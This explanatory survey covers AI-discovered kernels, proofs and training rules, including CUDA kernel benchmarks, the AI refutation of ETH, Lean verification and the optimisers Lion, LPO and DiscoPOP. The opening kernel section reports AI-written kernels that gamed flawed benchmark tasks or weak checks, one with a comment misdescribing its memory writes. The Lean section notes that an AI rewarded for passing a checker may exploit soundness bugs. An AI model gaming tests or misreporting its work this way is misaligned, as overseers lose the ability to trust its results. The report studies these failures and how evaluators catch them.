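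That estimate held up fairly well. In September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. The paper also includes the full code of two of the misleading kernels.

One of these kernels ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task was to apply a long calculation to a block of data, average the results into a single number at each position, and pass that number through a function called softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a list with only one number always becomes 1. The kernel contains all the loops for the long calculation, but it never uses their result and writes the same constant everywhere. The reason appears in a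 code comment: the softmax of a single value is "always 1.0". The compiler probably deleted the unused loops, which would explain the speed.

This kernel gives the right answers, so it would pass even a perfect correctness check. The task was at fault because its answer was constant. The Stanford lab has since changed the tasks in which a softmax followed an average in this way.

The other kernel ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch at multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, so the product is the second matrix with each row scaled by one number. With 2 and 3 on the diagonal, the rows (1, 4) and (5, 6) become (2, 8) and (15, 18). PyTorch's version did the full multiplication, including the zeros. The kernel's shortcut is correct, but any programmer would know it, and the speed-up is large mostly because PyTorch's version was a poor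 baseline.

Its code also contains a bug. The kernel handles columns in groups of 128. If the matrix has 130 columns, the second group runs past the end of each row, and the kernel writes zeros into memory that belongs to the next row. According to the comment above the line that does this, it writes only within bounds. The original benchmark missed the bug because it tested each task on a single input size.

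People who understand what limits a kernel's speed can also catch false speed-ups before reading the code, using the kind of calculation shown earlier for tiles. An H100 cannot multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in less than 0.138 milliseconds, so a kernel that seems to do so must be skipping work. The Stanford lab still recommends carefully inspecting every high-scoring kernel, because models keep finding new tricks.

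Later researchers have followed this advice. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's, using Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

### Passing tests and proving equivalence

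A fair evaluator with sensible tasks can still pass a wrong kernel, partly because it can't require identical answers. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The true total is 1,008, so neither answer is exact.

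Tiling changes the order of additions, so a correct kernel's output may differ slightly from the original's. Evaluators therefore accept any answer within some tolerance, such as the 0.00001 that Lange and colleagues used in their September paper. But if the correct answers all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that always returns 0 will pass. Lange and colleagues excluded several tasks because their outputs fell in that range.

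Tests also cover few of the possible inputs. Gorantala and colleagues found that their first evaluator for one logic gate hadn't checked every value of a three-input lookup table, which they could fix by testing them all. But no evaluator can try every pair of large matrices, and randomly chosen matrices may miss the rare values that cause errors. The Stanford lab now offers test inputs from a wider range of distributions, some with more extreme values, which makes errors easier to find but doesn't rule them out.

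In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) presented Volta, which they describe as the first program that can prove two GPU kernels equivalent on every input. It works on matrix multiplications, convolutions and several kinds of attention, whether a person, a language model or a compiler optimised them. The method is sound, so it never declares two kernels equivalent when they are not. For a certain class of kernels it is also complete, so it can always determine whether two kernels are equivalent.

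In *LARK* (November 2026), AI agents write a proof that a kernel computes the same function as a short PyTorch program, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The researchers had to describe in Lean what each low-level GPU instruction does, and the proof is reliable only if that description is accurate. Older tools prove less. GPUVerify, for example, can show that the parallel parts of a kernel don't interfere with each other, but not that the kernel computes the correct result.

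Rounding also complicates the proofs, because two kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can give different answers on a real chip. To prove them equal, one has to treat the numbers as exact and then show separately that the rounding errors stay small.

These methods haven't yet replaced human reviewers everywhere. In May 2026, half a year after Volta, Gorantala and colleagues called automatic equivalence checking of their encryption kernels an unsolved research problem.

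Where a proof exists, it fully establishes what the kernel computes. It does not explain the kernel's speed, since the same proof would hold if the new kernel were slower than the old one. For AI safety, knowing what a kernel computes may matter more than knowing why it is fast, because a mistake in what it computes could change a model's behaviour, while a mistaken belief about why it is fast mostly wastes money.

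### What the kernels have in common

Most kernels written by language models seem to combine techniques that GPU programmers already use. Lange, Prasad and colleagues grouped the kernels in Sakana's archive by similarity and had a language model summarise each group. The summaries listed standard methods such as tiling, unrolling loops and merging several operations into one. The researchers also noticed that the models repeatedly used similar strategies and often failed to use the GPU's dedicated matrix multiplication units.

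*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) built a list of techniques into the search. The system uses patterns in each kernel's code to rate it from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, which cover how it uses memory, how far it departs from the original algorithm and how it coordinates parallel work. This gives 64 categories, and the system keeps the fastest kernel in each. On the algorithm scale, level 0 is a direct translation from PyTorch, level 1 merges operations, level 2 reformulates the calculation as FlashAttention does, and level 3 is a new or fundamentally better algorithm. A reader can learn from the labels which techniques a kernel contains, but not how much each contributes to its speed.

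In the September tests by Lange and colleagues, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while a kernel for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The researchers suggest that the kernels for the simple operations relied on patterns specific to the sizes in the search. They didn't predict beforehand which kernels would transfer to new sizes, so knowing the techniques wasn't enough to pass the prediction test here.

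Explanations help the search systems as well as people. A profiler measures how a kernel uses the chip, for example how long it waits for memory. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), language models given the profiler's raw numbers wrote worse kernels than models given no measurements. The models did much better when small programs, based on human experts' rules of thumb, first turned the numbers into plain-language advice. *CuTeGen* (2026) reports that models that saw measurements too early began adjusting tile sizes and missed larger improvements to the kernel's structure, so for matrix multiplication the system withholds the measurements until later.

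These systems are increasingly used in practice. Google made AlphaEvolve available to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to all cloud customers in July 2026. Meta has its own system, KernelEvolve, for writing kernels for several types of AI chip (cited in *JAXBench*, 2026). Wiedemann and colleagues mention a model trained to write CUDA that beat one of Nvidia's own matrix multiplication libraries by 11%.

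Human expertise still improved AI-written kernels in a 2026 contest for Nvidia's B200 GPUs. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from the Chinese company Baidu, which used coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents either worked on their own or had help from experts, who suggested which optimisations to try and supplied good kernels to learn from. The kernels written with expert help were faster for every type of operation the team evaluated.

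## Algorithms and constructions that arrive with a proof

In 2026 general AI models began to return algorithms together with proofs that they work. The best-known, from October, is an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that refuted one of the central hypotheses of computer science. People posted simpler proofs within days, and within about five weeks their explanations had passed all four tests. No explanation of the record 4 × 4 matrix multiplication schemes has done so. But the 3-SAT algorithm was one of the year's most famous results, and AI models have produced hundreds of others that attracted much less attention.

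The earlier search systems needed an evaluator that could measure each candidate, which would not have worked here. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. A timing test would therefore never show a gain, and the only evidence that the algorithm is faster is the accompanying argument.

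### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best earlier algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 2^(0.39n).

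Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under ETH, better algorithms could reduce the constant in the exponent from 0.39, but not below c. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers cared about ETH mainly because so much followed from it. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time.

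OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH independently. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI posted its preprint a day later and announced the result on 26 October. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one, and both take time

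2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent divided by n shrinks to zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the ratio would be about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰.

### OpenAI's method: change the problem until it splits

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's main method using only school algebra. Suppose 100 variables fall into two groups of 50, and no clause mixes the groups. We can then count the good assignments for each group separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard problems don't split like this, because their clauses tie all the variables together.

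OpenAI's method therefore builds a family of altered problems, controlled by a number T. The problem is the original one at T = 0 and almost splits at certain other values of T. Dias and Lima give an example with the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause "a or b" has the score 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding the results gives 5, the number of satisfying assignments.

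Now suppose we replace x₂ with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, but only in the second clause. The two assignments with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 now score 1 − T each instead of 1, and the rest score the same as before, so the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃". The clauses then no longer share a variable, so the total is the product of two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T with slope −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5.

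In a real problem, the total is a polynomial of much higher degree. The algorithm computes its value and many of its rates of change at a few values of T, then uses these to reconstruct the value at T = 0. The altered problems also don't split completely, because clauses can still depend on short summaries of other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. The algorithm must go through every combination of summary values.

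This creates three kinds of work, and reducing one can increase another. Smaller groups need more summaries, while using fewer summaries or fewer values of T requires more rates of change. Most of the difficulty in the proof is keeping all three well below 2ⁿ. The method gives a slightly weaker running time than the one above. OpenAI's preprint obtains the better running time in an appendix by combining tables of numbers along a network.

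### Anthropic's method: merge points in a network

Anthropic's algorithm turns 3-SAT into a problem that Majdoddin (2026) calls the clique sum in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The problem has K points, with a line between every pair and a string of bits on each line. Each point has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its lines. Each choice of strings for all the lines therefore selects one number from each table, and the clique sum adds up the products of these K numbers over all choices. With three points, the clique sum is trace(ABC), the quantity from which Grochow and Moore derived Strassen's scheme.

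The algorithm merges points to make the problem smaller, but lines that cross get in the way. Arrange four points in a square and consider the two diagonals. Each end of a diagonal has its own copy of the string, and the copies have to match. A version with single bits shows how the algorithm deals with this. Let x and v be the top and bottom copies on one diagonal, and y and u the top and bottom copies on the other. Then

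2 × [x = v and y = u] = R + C,

where the bracket is 1 if both pairs match and 0 otherwise. If x + y + u + v is odd, R and C are both 0. If it is even,

R = s(x, y) s(v, u) and C = s(x, u) s(v, y),

where s is −1 if both of its bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. When x = v = 1 and y = u = 0, R and C are both 1 and add up to 2. When x = y = 0 and u = v = 1, neither pair matches, and the sum is −1 + 1 = 0.

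Originally the top and bottom rows had to agree on two bits. In R they only have to agree on one bit, whether x + y is odd. In C, the same is true of the left and right columns. Each term therefore takes little computation to merge in one direction, and the algorithm can choose rows or columns separately for each term.

The minus sign in s is the one in i × i = −1. Anthropic's version uses the octonions, an eight-part extension of the complex numbers, to handle three bits at once, so it applies the identity only a third as many times. This keeps the number of terms down, because each application doubles it.

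The merged points form a smaller clique sum, and the algorithm repeats the process on it. Each additional level squares K, the number of points the algorithm can start with, and reduces the exponent per bit by a constant factor. In the strongest version, that factor is √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent then falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which accounts for the square root in the running time.

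### Simpler proofs and what people did with them

By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's, and notes that both aimed for simplicity rather than the best running time. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a new proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained. It is 18 pages long, compared with about 60 for OpenAI's. So ETH can be refuted without advanced mathematics or the best possible bound.

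The simpler proofs also helped people extend the result. O'Donnell's paper credits Bernardo Subercaseaux with observing that the 3-SAT algorithm lets an ordinary machine simulate t steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer that can guess the right choice at every step, in fewer than exponentially many steps. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) improved the saving and proved a general rule for carrying over future improvements. Majdoddin found that Anthropic's method can also count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, which refutes a separate hypothesis about maximising the number of satisfied clauses.

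The most informative work estimates how large a problem must be before the algorithms start to help. For problems with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculated that Anthropic's proof guarantees an improvement on the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^33,858 clauses. He reduced this threshold to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). For general 3-SAT, he lowered his estimate from about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion).

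He also explained why the numbers are so large. Any algorithm that merges points in a grid, as Anthropic's does, gains nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, however well it is tuned, so a practical version would need a new kind of step. Dias and Lima proved a similar limit for one form of OpenAI's main method. On typical random problems, the computation it needs grows at least as fast as 2^(c√n) for some fixed c. This is because a term that equals 1 at T = 0 can reach zero at only a few values of T, so few links can be cut at once.

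These limits are predictions because they rule out improvements that nobody has tried yet. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts more broadly that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method people use for such problems in practice.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) identified a hypothesis from 1990 that can replace ETH. They showed that it amounts to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not close to that fast, so researchers can still use the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, although the resulting lower bounds are weaker.

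How much of this understanding belongs to people is less clear. Mazor and Pass say that the main ideas are theirs, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions. Majdoddin chose the questions and takes responsibility for the answers, but Claude models searched for the proofs and drafted the text. Anthropic's paper is on Hexagon, a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

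### More pairs of points at distance 1

An OpenAI model had also disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. His own construction was a square grid. In a large grid, a point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², and 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid so that a well-chosen distance becomes 1 gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model constructed sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n.

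The grid points can be written as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. When the grid is shrunk by a factor of 5, one of the steps of length 1 between points is (3 + 4i)/5, which equals (2 + i)/(2 − i). This step exists because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The prime 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) gives another, and multiplying steps gives more. The model replaced these numbers with larger and larger number systems, in which a single prime can split into many factors. The number of steps and the number of points both grow exponentially with the size of the system, so the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of points. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s guarantees that suitable systems exist.

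*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom, Gowers and six other mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the argument that the nine had checked themselves, and relates it to Erdős's grid. Will Sawin, one of the nine, also worked out that the exponent can be about 1.014. The ingredients were decades old, as they were for AlphaEvolve's hypercubes. But here the mathematicians started from an argument, whereas people had only a list of coordinates for AlphaEvolve's 593 touching balls.

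Mathematicians have also written an exposition of the AI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that every network in which no single link is the only connection between two parts has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

### What a Lean proof tells the reader

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. When Lean accepts a proof, readers can know that the formal statement is true without checking every step. An accepted proof is much stronger evidence than AlphaEvolve's scores, and is especially useful for an algorithm that nobody can test by running it.

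But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For instance, any statement about all whole numbers that are both positive and negative is true, because no such numbers exist. Szeider read the Lean statement for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker running time that still refutes ETH.

According to a Xena blog passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

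A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the accompanying papers also say that there are infinitely many.

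Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says that in many cases nobody has done this systematically. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. An AI system rewarded for passing the checker may look for such bugs.

A correct Lean proof may explain very little. Lean can verify Gauss's three-multiplication formula with a single command, "ring", which expands both sides and compares them, but this doesn't show where the idea came from.

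People can also check a proof without understanding why it works. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. Fortnow uses the story partly to defend OpenAI's papers from complaints about their writing, since early versions of human proofs are often messy too.

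### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that they cover 372 groups of results, and that OpenAI estimates each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign.

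People can't explain results nearly this fast. Ellenberg and his colleagues took several days to understand AlphaEvolve's hypercube program, which was an easy case. One expert who spent a week on each of the 372 groups of results would need about seven years. Experts can work in parallel, but many of the problems are so specialised that few people could explain the answers, and those people also have new releases to read.

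The release conflicted with a long-standing norm. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week earlier, says that mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. AI makes it possible to publish an argument that nobody involved understands. The paper's recommendations drew on more than 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's announcement, without details, that it had many results. The paper also recommends that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

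Conferences face the same problem on a smaller scale. The 2027 programme committee of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now limits authors to five submissions each, publishes submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may still use AI. The limit doesn't seem to have kept submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November, while the two previous conferences drew about 800. A video is a reasonable test of whether an author can explain a proof, but a weak one if nobody can ask questions.

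Nobody appears to have counted how many of OpenAI's results people have since explained. The known expositions are mostly of famous results, and one of these, the refutation of ETH, wasn't part of the original 722. People have also explained the method for multiplying matrices in about n^2.25 operations. Besides Shpilka's exposition, Majdoddin cites two independent preprints that prove the same exponent. OpenAI had also shown that multiplying an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix takes roughly n² operations for k up to about 0.465, and the preprints extend this to 0.5.

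For the less famous results, the first readable account may come from another AI model. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them, and that readers can ask it for help when they get stuck. He hopes that people, alone or with AI, will then write simpler versions. Such accounts can save readers a lot of time, but a clearly written proof isn't evidence that any person has understood it.

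## Training rules and optimisers found by search

A better kernel makes training more efficient, but the rules that adjust a model's weights help determine what the finished model is like. Searches have found several such rules, and people have explained them best when the rule was a short program or they could turn it into one. When the rule is a neural network, they have identified some of its parts but have not explained how the whole works. Even fully explaining a training rule reveals little about what a network trained with it has learned.

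During training, a loss function measures how badly a network is doing. The gradient shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for large models when this research began, stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

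### Lion, an optimiser in three lines

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search at Google for a better optimiser. The system started from AdamW, written as a short program, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time, choosing from 45 mathematical functions. The evaluator used each program to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes. Each search ran for about three days on 100 TPU chips.

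Some searches kept finding programs that scored higher on small models but did worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on larger and larger tasks. They also preferred simple programs, which they expected to work more widely.

The raw output was far from simple. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect. After software had removed these, the winning program still had 12 statements, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The researchers simplified it further by hand:

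- They deleted the hyperbolic cosine, because the next step overwrote its result.
- They deleted the arcsine and a statement that limited the size of the gradient, because the program worked just as well without them.
- Three statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. This leaves only the number's sign, so one function could replace all three.
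- Two averaging steps, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1, were equivalent to a single one with a factor of about 0.99.

They called the result Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and a running average of past gradients m, known as the momentum, Lion does the following at each step:

1. Compute c = 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. Subtract η × (sign(c) + λw) from w.
3. Replace m with 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

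Suppose w = 0.5, m = 0.2, g = −3, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Then c = 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12, so the sign is −1. Lion subtracts 0.001 × (−1 + 0.05) = −0.00095, which raises w to 0.50095. The momentum becomes 0.198 − 0.03 = 0.168. The latest gradient was strong enough to reverse the direction of this step, but the momentum is still positive, so the next gradient would have to be below about −1.5 to raise the weight again.

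A gradient of −300 would have changed w by the same amount, because only the sign of c matters. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. One vision model needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW but only eight with Lion.

Some practical advice follows from the rule. Lion moves every weight by nearly the full step, so it needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, which in turn requires a larger λ to keep the same pull towards zero.

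Why Lion often gives better models is less clear. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. In support, they report that one vision model made more errors on its training images with Lion than with AdamW, but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new ones. However, language models trained with Lion on 300 billion tokens predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, another human-designed optimiser, though they did somewhat better on other tests.

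A separate search also found an optimiser that uses sign-based updates, which *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) treats as further evidence that such updates work. The optimiser omits a correction that Adam, AdamW's predecessor, makes early in training, and starts with small steps instead. The paper suggests that the correction and the small steps do a similar job, so an optimiser may not need both. Its other explanations are just as tentative. For example, the optimiser gives more weight to recent gradients than Adam does, which the paper suggests may be only because the search used training runs of just 500 steps.

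### The problem Lion solves

Lion was published without a proof that it would reach a good solution. Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin supplied one eight months later, in October 2023. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* proves that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The bound follows from the second line of the rule, and is 0.1 when λ = 10. With a weight of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the decay term λw is 3, so the bracket is either 2 or 4, and the weight falls to 0.28 or 0.26 whatever the gradient is. The weight keeps falling until it reaches 0.1. At that point λw is 1 and the bracket is 0 or 2, so the weight can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise.

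It is harder to show that Lion makes progress inside the bounds, because momentum can carry the weights past a low point and raise the loss for a while. The researchers found a different quantity that never rises:

H = loss + κ × the sum of (|m| + λwm) over all weights,

where κ is a fixed number. Inside the bounds, λw lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum is negative. Roughly speaking, the sum accounts for the momentum in the way that kinetic energy accounts for a rolling ball's speed. The ball can roll uphill for a while, but friction steadily reduces its total energy. The cleanest version of the proof treats training as a continuous motion, and the paper also analyses separate steps. The researchers say that they found H by working backwards from two inequalities, "with some guesswork".

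People can check the proof's predictions. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with λ = 10, all its weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps. With λ = 0, which sets no bound, the weights kept growing.

Increasing λ should also speed up training, and it should not raise the final loss until the bounds exclude the best weights. In a toy problem with two weights, the best values are 1.5 and 0, so the loss should start to rise when the bound, 1/λ, falls below 1.5, at λ ≈ 0.67. The researchers report a threshold of about 0.6. For an image network, whose best weights aren't known in advance, they found by experiment that the training loss began to rise above λ = 0.56.

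They could also extend the idea by replacing the sign function with another suitable function, which gives an optimiser that solves a different problem. For example, an optimiser that ignores every c close to zero adds a penalty on large weights, of a kind that leaves many weights at exactly zero.

The theory that explains Lion has also helped people understand Muon, a newer, human-designed optimiser. Chen, Li and Liu (2026), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that Muon with weight decay belongs to the same family as Lion. It limits how far each matrix of weights can stretch a vector, whereas Lion limits each weight separately.

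This account makes Lion one of the best-explained outputs of any search, because researchers can use it to predict Lion's behaviour, derive the algorithm and extend it. The account shows which problem Lion solves, but doesn't explain why solving that problem gives more accurate models than AdamW does. Chen, Liu and colleagues say only that the bounds may help a network do well on new data.

### A neural network turned into a formula

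In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) began with a neural network and ended with two lines of mathematics. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse.

In each case, the advantage, A, is an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, and the ratio, r, is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Large changes in probability are risky because A is only an estimate. PPO, a standard human-designed method, therefore stops adjusting r based on that case once r has moved far enough in the intended direction, often to 1.2 or 0.8.

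The researchers replaced PPO's hard limit with a penalty calculated by a small neural network with 128 hidden units. They trained this network for two days on four GPUs, scoring it by how well a simulated robot called Ant performed after learning with it. The resulting method, Learnt Policy Optimisation, also beat PPO on most of the tasks not used in the search.

The researchers had made the network easy to study by giving it only r and A, in several transformed versions, so a single two-dimensional picture could show its behaviour for every input. They left out other information partly because it would have made the analysis harder. They had also restricted the search to penalties that are never negative and have no effect at r = 1. An existing theorem guarantees that any such penalty leads to steady improvement, at least in an idealised setting, so the guarantee would hold whichever penalty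 the search found.

The pictures showed two features that appeared consistently, and the researchers wrote a formula that reproduces both. The agent maximises rA minus a penalty, which is

- max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)A, if A is zero or positive
- max(0, y − 0.6 tanh(y/0.6)), with y = A log r, if A is negative.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The table shows how strongly each method pushes r up (positive numbers) or down (negative numbers), with PPO's limits set to 0.8 and 1.2.

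| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push from PPO | Push from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

For good actions, the formula keeps pushing the probability up after PPO has stopped, but the push gradually weakens. It weakens fastest for actions that look extremely good. At r = 1, an action with A = 3 gets three times the push of one with A = 1, but once both have doubled in probability, it gets a smaller push than the other. Lu and colleagues think this is sensible because extreme advantages may be estimation errors.

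For bad actions, the formula lowers the probability only to a certain point, then pushes it back up. With A = −1, that point is about 56% of the old probability. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that have done badly so far. Both features spread probability over more actions, an effect Lu and colleagues measured during training. Other methods add a separate reward for exploring, but here the penalty alone is enough.

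The formula performed as well as the network it came from, on simulated robots and on small arcade games. So the explanation passed the kind of test that Herrmann and Pallez used for c12, when they ran their own explanation as a program. The researchers had also noticed sharp spikes in the network's behaviour near r = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so the spikes were probably accidents of how the network represents functions. Lu and colleagues warn that the result may depend on details of the PPO implementation that the search built on.

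Software can do part of this work by fitting formulas to learned algorithms automatically, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes. The software can choose a formula that balances accuracy against simplicity, but the formula that matched the learned algorithm most closely consistently worked better. Details that a person might have dropped to simplify the formula were therefore worth keeping.

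### A loss function written by a language model

DiscoPOP is a loss function written by a language model. It is used to train language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the search, which prompted the model for loss functions in code to replace the one in Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method, and tested them directly on the final task.

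The formula appears in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). Let x measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The loss is

(1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)).

The first part is the logistic loss from Direct Preference Optimization, and the second is the exponential loss. The number s sets the weight of each part. At the start of training x is 0 and s is ½, so the two parts count equally. As x rises, the exponential loss counts for more.

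The paper can explain this much, and it offers some intuition for the mix, such as that the logistic loss copes well with moderate differences. But it describes the shape of the curve around the starting point as surprising. The loss for τ = 0.05 shows why:

| x | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.806 | 0.787 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.815 |

Training moves towards a lower loss. At x = 0 that means moving left, towards the answer that people rejected.

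At x = 0, the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1. When τ is small, even a slight rise in x shifts the mix quickly towards the exponential loss, so the total goes up. If τ were above about 0.10, the total would fall at x = 0 instead. The formula doesn't show whether the odd slope helps the language model or whether DiscoPOP does well in spite of it. As with FunSearch's packing rule c14, a person can work through every step of the formula without seeing why anyone would choose it.

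### Optimisers that are neural networks

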